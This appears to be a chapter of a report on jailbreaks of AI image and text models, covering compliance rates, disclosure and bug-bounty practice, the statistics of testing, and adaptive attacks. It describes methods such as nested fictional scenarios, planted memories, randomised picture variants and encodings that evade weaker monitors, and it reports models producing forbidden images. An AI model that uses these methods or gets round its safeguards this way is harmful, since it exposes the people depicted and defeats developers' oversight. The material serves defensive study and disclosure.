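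Journalists can measure how often a model complies by counting their attempts. Malwarebytes cites a test in which Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, but Grok complied most of the time in both rounds. This is a different kind of failure from a bypass that needs a planted memory or many tries. Kharlapenko and colleagues' RISE system also shows that outsiders can measure rates on commercial image generators if they record failed attempts.

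The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A shocking picture makes a better news story than a chatbot that gives slightly too much chemistry advice in response to a photographed question, and editors can describe the picture or print it with parts covered. Gray Swan's contestants produced thousands of confirmed image jailbreaks, but hardly any reached the news, so the shortage of well-known image jailbreaks in 2026 is poor evidence that they are rare. The joke prompt had gone through a further selection before Mindgard saw it, because people who got a boring picture had little reason to post it.

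Security companies have commercial reasons to publish. In its July post, Mindgard argues that organisations need independent red teaming, which it sells, and ends by offering a free risk checklist. Its commercial interest doesn't mean the pictures are fake, but it is a reason to choose a dramatic title and to call the prompt "almost a skeleton key" that works on a variety of models, when Grok is the only new one it documents. A firm that spent a month attacking an image generator without success would have much less to gain from announcing the result.

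Even the explanation of how a developer missed a bypass is usually an outsider's reconstruction. Mindgard's account of trusted memories is plausible and fits what its researchers saw, but OpenAI confirmed only that there had been a bug. OpenAI could also count how many people got a forbidden image by searching its records of users' prompts and the pictures its filters let through for variants of the joke. OpenAI says in the September card that it has evaluated how harms manifest in production, but it publishes no figures from that work.

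## How outside findings reach developers and the public

Someone who finds an image jailbreak can tell the developer privately, claim a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw), contact a journalist or post the attack online. Researchers publishing a paper often use coordinated disclosure. Azulay and colleagues, for example, notified developers before publishing their four image attacks.

| Route | The finder | The developer | Other developers with the same flaw |
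|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | May get no reply | Has time for a fix | Usually hear nothing |
| Bug bounty | May get money, often with a duty of silence | Gets reports on the harms it chose | Usually hear nothing |
| Coordinated disclosure | Gets a publication, after a wait | Gets advance notice and a date | Get notice if someone contacts them |
| Press inquiry | Gets attention and an outside witness | Has to answer quickly and in public | Read the story, often without the prompt |
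| Public posting | Gets credit at once | Gets no warning | Learn the details when attackers do |

The last column matters because many jailbreaks work on more than one product. Mindgard's altered joke prompt worked on ChatGPT and Grok, and FigStep worked on models from several developers. A private report to OpenAI doesn't help xAI fix Grok unless someone shares it with xAI.

### Which jailbreaks earn a reward

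The main public bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse of its products, but wrote that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program". For example, it won't pay for reports of models using rude language or giving out information that a search engine would find. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

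Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for companies. In the May 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from the bounty but asks people to report them by email, with enough detail to replicate the problem. It doesn't mention payment for these reports. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a different email address for the same kind of report, so finders may not know which to use.

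Google started a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program does not cover jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the top reward as $30,000, a figure that probably includes bonuses. By the launch, Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, and two of its managers admitted that the scope of those earlier rewards "wasn't always clear". Google (2023) had already ruled out paying for harmful answers that were available elsewhere online.

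Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's policy mentions image attacks. Under OpenAI's rules, the victim's identity matters more than whether the attack uses an image. Hidden instructions that hijack another person's agent, as in InkJect, could earn a reward if they work at least half the time, and I see no obvious reason why putting them in a picture would disqualify them. A user who hides a forbidden request in a picture would normally earn no reward. Mindgard's planted memories might have qualified as an exception if the programme had existed in January, because they produced nude pictures of real people and OpenAI had a specific feature to fix. It is more doubtful that the joke prompt would have qualified, since it's hard to name a "discrete" step that would have fixed it.

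Developers have practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks from bounty programmes. Gray Swan's contestants produced 14,448 confirmed image jailbreaks in about a month, and paying even $100 for each would have cost $1.4 million. Bounty programmes normally avoid this by paying once for each underlying flaw, as Anthropic does for bugs in its code, but the flaws behind a set of jailbreaks are much harder to count. The contest's winner used one role-play template on every goal, which could count as one flaw or as a separate flaw in each model.

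Companies pay for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in August 2024. It raised this to $25,000 the following year for an invitation-only test of its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biology challenge.

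Few participants in jailbreak contests win any money. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them passed all eight levels with a single, fully universal jailbreak.

An attack that used pictures could presumably win one of these prizes, because the rules specify what an attack must achieve, not its medium. But the prizes are mostly for extracting dangerous technical knowledge, so a tester who finds a reliable way to make an image generator undress real people has no comparable reward.

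### What finders may publish

Rewards often come with conditions. For example, OpenAI's biology testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a tester who wins a reward may be unable to describe the attack in a paper or warn another developer about it.

Anthropic's bounty policy is friendlier in tone. Anthropic writes that it "fully support[s] researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities", and it promises never to stop finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But it also asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from Anthropic. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation, so a finder who follows the rules could in theory wait indefinitely.

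The same policy contains a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. One condition is that the tester's sole purpose is to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, which a university team comparing six companies' models may struggle to meet. It is also unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, since the policy excludes them from the bounty programme.

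Most testers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Cui and colleagues avoided the most harmful requests partly because they risked being blocked. Such caution leaves a gap in the published evidence on the requests where a failure would be most serious.

People who test image generators also face a legal risk, because some images are illegal to possess however they were made. A company can't waive criminal law, so a developer's safe harbour doesn't protect a tester who generates such an image.

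### A common system for reporting flaws

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system modelled on software security, where outsiders have reported flaws to companies for decades. They argued that AI developers should accept reports of safety failures as well as conventional security bugs. People reporting a flaw would use a standard form to identify the system and version and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and protect people who test in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. Because many flaws transfer between models, a coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

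A form like this would have helped in several cases from 2026, such as the disagreement between Axios and Mindgard over Grok, particularly if it also had a field for the number of failed attempts.

Some of this now partly exists. Anthropic's policy includes a limited safe harbour, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts many problems that aren't conventional security bugs. Most recent work has been on rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, after a dispute over its model Claude Fable 5, and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for software flaws, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

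On the draft scale, Anthropic rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding up scores on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

If the first score is zero, the overall rating is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and this rule would work badly for image generators. Open image models can already make nude pictures of real people, so a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to do the same would arguably give an attacker nothing new, but it would still matter a great deal to the person pictured.

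On the fourth question, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Anthropic has said it will use the scale to calibrate its response, so publishing a technique may raise its rating and lead to a faster fix.

Longpre and colleagues' coordination centre seems to have made the least progress. Anthropic had argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a process for disclosing risks and fixes to each other. Yet in June 2026 the company wrote that the industry still had no agreed way even to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

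### The dispute over Fable 5

The dispute that led to Anthropic's scale involved text rather than images, but it is the most dramatic example so far of what can happen when there is no agreed procedure for handling an outside report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their findings reached the US government, which imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone until 1 July.

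Experts disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who helped found the practice of bug bounties, said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Techzine's *Fix this code*, which traces the affair to the plain request in its title, reports that she concluded the report didn't describe a jailbreak. Anthropic had given her the report, though she said the company wasn't paying her (Willison, 2026). Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The report stayed private, so everyone else had to rely on these accounts.

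*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a permanent government process to prevent a repeat. Officials would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, rate the risk and authorise public disclosure. The process would add the cross-developer testing that most current routes lack. It would also give the government a say over what finders publish, which some researchers will dislike as much as needing a company's permission.

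### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

In an earlier case, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported internally in December 2023 that he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI, and he did. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he complied. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state.

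Microsoft and OpenAI both replied that they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety systems. Jones disagreed, but outsiders couldn't determine who was right because he had not published the technique.

In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, and this time journalists could check his examples. CNBC recreated violent and sexualised pictures using fairly ordinary prompts. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for raising them. Within days it blocked some of the terms in CNBC's story, but CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" still produced bloody scenes.

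Jones's two attempts differed in publicity, but the March examples may also have been better evidence than the December technique. Still, Microsoft visibly changed its product only after reporters had reproduced the problem, and the change seems to have covered particular words.

### Should finders publish?

Publishing a finding lets other people check it, which neither the Fable 5 report nor Jones's first report allowed. It also lets developers test their own models against attacks that others discovered. For example, any developer can run the attacks in the OmniSafeBench-MM toolkit before releasing a model, without waiting for a competitor to share its bug reports.

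But attackers can use the same material, just as ByteDance did when it built HACA from published techniques. People can also copy an attack without any software, as members of the public did when they tried the prompt after the BBC's story about ChatGPT's violent pictures.

Publishing an attack also doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it. FigStep has been public since 2023 and still works on some much newer models. A developer that blocks the published wording may leave similar attacks working, and people can then use the published one to find them.

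Security researchers have long argued that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic repeats this argument to explain why it lets Fable 5 find some software flaws. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks because they are harder to fix. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a model learns what to refuse from examples, and nobody can list every request it should refuse. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that ordinary software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

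Fixes to closed models reach users more reliably than fixes to ordinary software. When OpenAI changes a filter, every ChatGPT user gets the change at once, whereas many people never install software updates. Developers of open models can't do this, because copies of the old weights stay in circulation. Publishing a working attack on an open model therefore exposes its users for as long as they keep running the old weights.

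Many finders compromise by describing the method and holding back the prompts, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did with RISE. How much to publish might sensibly depend on how easily the flaw can be fixed. Rehberger's data leak came from one feature of an app, so there was little reason to hide the details once OpenAI had had a chance to turn that feature off. A trick like object replacement has many variations and no obvious patch. Its finders could publish the mechanism and success rates and send the exact prompts privately to each developer, although this only helps if the developers read the reports they receive.

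### How quickly fixes come and whether they last

The evidence on response times consists mostly of single cases. One of the better documented cases involves two text jailbreaks that worked on most of the big chatbots. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles disclosure of software flaws, reported them to the chatbots' developers. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is listed among the affected services, but Microsoft is missing from the list of notified companies.

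By publication, only DeepSeek had a statement on the list. The company called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. The centre nevertheless wrote that "various affected vendors" had made statements and altered their services. It didn't name them, so readers can't tell which vendors' users were safer as a result.

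One of the two jailbreaks, called Inception, prompts the model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. It came up again this month in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of a researcher's article for IEEE Spectrum. The researcher says Anthropic had marked his report of Inception as "resolved", but that the same prompts still worked on Claude when he tried them a few days before the company's stock market debut on 19 November. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his messages about it. If this is the attack that the CERT centre reported, Anthropic had known about it for about 20 months.

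That is one person's account, and "resolved" may have meant only that a fix worked on the Claude model of the time. Anthropic has replaced its models repeatedly since then, and a new model can lack a protection that an older one had. The researcher reportedly thinks even a basic list of banned phrases would have stopped his prompts. It probably would have, but anyone could then have reworded the prompts to avoid the list.

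The Fable 5 repair was quick by comparison. Within 18 days of the export order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company was under unusual pressure because its newest models were offline and the government was involved. The figure covers only that technique, and the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Willison (2026) quoted an argument that blocking harmless requests is unavoidable, because defenders make the same requests as those in the report when they fix bugs.

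It is harder to establish whether publicity speeds up repairs in general. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on dozens of ordinary software flaws that the company Alt Security found in tools built on an Anthropic standard. Fixes were available for the five flaws that the company had identified publicly, while many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed. The fixes may have led to the publicity rather than the other way round, because finders often wait for a fix before they publish.

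The dates Mindgard published are almost the only public evidence of how developers handle reports of image jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days, but acknowledging a report doesn't mean fixing the problem, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to publish how long they take to answer jailbreak reports, how many reports lead to a change, or how many of those changes carry over to the next model. Mindgard's researchers retested ChatGPT, which is how the public knows it could still make nude deepfakes in June.

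## What a passed test can and cannot rule out

If ChatGPT had refused every request when Mindgard's researchers retested it, nobody would have known whether OpenAI's fix had worked or the researchers had given up too early. Developers face the same uncertainty whenever a test finds no jailbreaks.

A clean test does put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had probability *p* of working, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

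(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. OpenAI's Images 2.0 test used 3,112 prompts. With that many clean attempts, the 95% upper bound would be 3/3,112, or just under 0.1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million clean attempts.

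The bound covers only attempts that resemble those in the test. If OpenAI's staff wrote 3,112 prompts and none of them worked, the bound would apply to further prompts the same staff wrote in the same way. It would not apply to instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory, even if the test were ten times as large.

### From one attempt to a hundred

OpenAI's real test wasn't clean. In instant mode, 27 of the 3,112 prompts led to a forbidden image that both checks missed, which is a rate of 0.87%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

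1 − (1 − 0.0087)^100 ≈ 58%

An attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 80 attempts. Because 27 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.57% to 1.26%, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is between 44% and 72%.

But independence is unrealistic because some prompts work much better than others. The table shows three hypothetical ways the same 0.87% average could be distributed across the prompts.

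| Spread of the failures | Retrying one random prompt 100 times | Trying 100 random prompts once each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 0.87% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| One prompt in 20 works 17% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 58% |
| 27 prompts in 3,112 always work, the rest never | 0.87% | 58% |

The instant-mode figures can't show which row is closest to the truth, because OpenAI generated only one image per prompt. In thinking mode, OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once, but it doesn't say how many different prompts produced the 58 images that both checks missed. The 6,944 thinking-mode attempts also provide less information than 6,944 separate prompts would, because a second failure on the same prompt reveals little about untried prompts.

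A real attacker would drop ideas that go nowhere and refine the ones that nearly work, which raises their chances above the 58% for prompts picked at random. A developer can lower those chances by cutting off the attacker's access. For example, OpenAI reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts.

### Thousands of variations on one picture

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on repeated attempts with images and sound. Hughes, Price and colleagues took the 159 HarmBench requests that Azulay and colleagues later used and drew each one as a picture of text. A program randomly varied the font, size, colour, position and background, and sent new versions until one worked or it had sent 7,200. For audio, it varied the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and added noise or music.

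With images, the share of requests that eventually worked ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, and with audio from 59% to 87% across four models. Images worked less often than typed text on the same models. On GPT-4o, for example, after 7,200 attempts, images had worked on 56% of requests and text on 87%. The researchers read every answer that their judge model flagged, but they counted partial information as a success.

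Successful attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rare. The image attack worked on 33% of the requests, about 50, and failed on the other hundred or so after up to 7,200 attempts each. The program therefore made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get those 50 successes. A tester who tried each request five times could easily have seen only refusals.

Hughes and colleagues also sent Claude a plain version of each of the 159 pictures, with white text on black, 500 times. None of these 79,500 attempts worked. By the rule of three, this is strong evidence about those pictures but much weaker evidence about new requests, because finding no successes across 159 requests only puts an upper bound of about 2% on the share of new ones that would work. The test gives no bound for other fonts and colours.

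The ASR rose with the number of attempts *N* roughly according to

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. As an invented example, take an attack that breaks 10% of requests within 100 attempts and 25% within 1,000. The formula predicts 43% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, 10% at 100 attempts would have meant 65% at 1,000 and practically 100% at 10,000. The slower rise is what one would expect when requests differ in difficulty.

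The researchers used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the attack success rate at 7,200 attempts, with an average error of 6.3 percentage points for images and 2.5 for audio. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that broke most easily.

They also found that a successful input worked again only about 20% of the time. A developer who receives such a jailbreak and tries it once will usually see a refusal. If each try had that 20% chance, ten tries would have an 89% chance of reproducing it at least once.

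All of these models are now old, and Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, so the attack success rates are no guide to current products. Small tests still have the same problem, though.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A refusal can be a near miss or nowhere close, and an ordinary test counts both as a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of the lost information by estimating the probability that each prompt gets a harmful answer, even when the answer they happen to see is harmless. For *n* different prompts with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

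1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempt formula without the assumption that all prompts are equally good. Most of the risk tends to come from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad those would be from the worst prompts in the test. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

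and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. For the highest scores, the points fall roughly on a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

They tried this on text requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but a clean test of 900 prompts gives no forecast.

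Most of these experiments used the exact probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which developers can see and outsiders often can't. In a smaller experiment that only sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of attempts. Nobody seems to have tried the method on image attacks. OpenAI could test it by running each of its 3,112 prompts many times, although generating that many images would be expensive.

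The method also depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The reported attack success rate for most of them was near zero on fixed collections of attacks. The team attacked each defence with methods that use the results of one attempt to design the next, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

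One defence, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those from an adaptive search. Two others, which use prompts to keep a model on its task, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

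People did even better than software. In a contest with more than 500 participants, contestants broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. (Hundreds of people against one program is not an even match, but a popular product has far more than 500 users.)

Most of the evidence concerns text, and most of the defences tested were research defences rather than the full safety stack of a commercial product. There is little reason to expect images to be safer. Nasr and colleagues describe their text methods as less reliable than the standard pixel attacks on image classifiers. The few image results are similar, since the AdaShield warning stopped most FigStep pictures but few of those produced by an automated search.

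Fixed tests remain common. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore much better at resisting those attacks, and probably similar ones. This result doesn't show how Astra would do against someone who studies its refusals for a week, so OpenAI also runs tests with adaptive attackers.

### Four reasons a test misses an attack

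More testing fixes only some of the problems that let an attack through.

| Reason for the miss | Example | Would more of the same trials help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | A picture that works once in thousands of attempts | Yes |
| An attack class nobody imagined | A request to restore a photograph that isn't attached | No |
| A judge that errs | A nudity detector that overlooks most nudity | Only if its errors are random |
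| A model or product that changed after testing | A newer model that can solve an old picture puzzle | No, the developer has to test again |

Imagination is the hardest of these to improve with money. Majumdar and colleagues compare red teaming to acceptance testing in software, where no amount of work before launch can anticipate every problem. New attack methods also keep appearing. A developer that finished testing in January 2026 couldn't have included Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute announced that February. The institute says this automated technique produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

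The rule of three assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share *c* of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*c* × *n*). NudeNet caught 8% of the nudity violations in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests on DALL·E 3. With that judge, 3,112 attempts with no detected violation would bound the true rate at 1.2%, not 0.1%. If the judge never recognises some type of image, the test gives no bound for that type.

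False alarms can also hide attacks. The program that Hughes and colleagues used stopped trying a request once the judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though more attempts might have succeeded. The researchers think this is why the success rate on Claude 3 Opus seemed to level off.

Greater capability can make an earlier pass unreliable, even without new features or filters. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had to develop further tests after testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a way of encoding text as a jumble of letters and digits. Similarly, a successor with better vision might understand a visual cipher that the old model misread, and comply with the hidden request. The old model's pass would then have been no evidence of safety, because it hadn't understood the request.

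The successor might also recognise the hidden request and refuse it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a contest on AI agents, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It also warns that a more capable model may understand an encoding that a weaker monitor can't.

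It would be sensible to keep the pictures that a model misunderstood and try them on the next model. OpenAI reran previously discovered jailbreaks on Astra, but those would not have included a puzzle that no earlier model could solve, because it would never have counted as a jailbreak.

### Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

Many red teamers would say that their aim is to find and fix the easy attacks, so that the remaining ones take more skill, time or money, and that nobody expects testing to prove a model unbreakable. According to CybersecAsia, NIST has similarly recommended continuous red teaming and regular updates instead of attempts at perfect prevention.

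If the effort needed to break a system is what matters, red teams should measure it. UK AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they needed ten minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the experts had to invent a new attack for the second system. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

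The figures for 2026 are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and got another system to comply by sending it thousands of automated prompts. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

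The research group FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of jailbreaking a model. In July it found no universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks below an estimated $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). A passed test covers only the attacks that were tried, so someone with a better idea might jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than $14,000.

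The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak depends on the expert's skill and access. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably have needed longer. But only the first attacker has to spend this time. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per person.

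The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies with the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, reports about five hours for well-defended biological requests and ten minutes for other kinds. A model can therefore look robust in its system card and still produce something embarrassing that people post online soon after launch. UK AISI gives no separate times for attacks that use images.

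The argument that safeguards help by making attacks harder is strongest for harms that take many steps. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs a long series of correct answers, and OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 are meant to block the attacker at several points. Delay also has some value because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes easy to obtain. A nude deepfake, however, needs only one success. At a success rate of 0.87%, one determined person could make the average of about 115 attempts needed in an afternoon.

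Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure if an attacker can break it with a moderate amount of computing power, such as a day on a cluster of chips. They gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would take. This standard is reasonable for a defence that claims to stop determined attackers. In a consumer product, though, a defence that only makes casual misuse tedious still prevents some harm.

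### Releasing in stages and checking the output

If testing before launch will always miss something, a developer can release the model to a limited group first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 and continued testing the model's safeguards during the preview. It also planned to run automated red teaming throughout deployment and to reserve the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders.

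A preview lets a developer run more trials on something close to the real product, and any flaw that appears reaches fewer people than it would after full release. It could also improve forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest-risk prompts in live use to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, and a developer could make the same estimate before admitting more users. But a preview is less likely to reveal attacks that nobody imagined if its users are trusted customers with no reason to attack, as most of GPT-4V's early testers were.

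Output filters deal more directly with attacks nobody has imagined, because they check the answer regardless of how the attacker got it. The small guard model that Azulay and colleagues tried on their visual cipher is an encouraging example. Nasr and colleagues are less optimistic about filters in general. Their adaptive search beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, and combining several didn't solve the problem. But those detectors had to recognise hidden instructions that often looked like routine office messages. Usable instructions for a weapon are easier to recognise, unless the attacker gets the model to write them in code.

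The material a filter catches also shows what earlier layers missed. In OpenAI's instant-mode test, the image check caught 129 forbidden pictures whose prompts had passed the prompt check. In everyday use, similar cases would show OpenAI which kinds of request its prompt check misses, perhaps before someone finds one that also gets past the image check.
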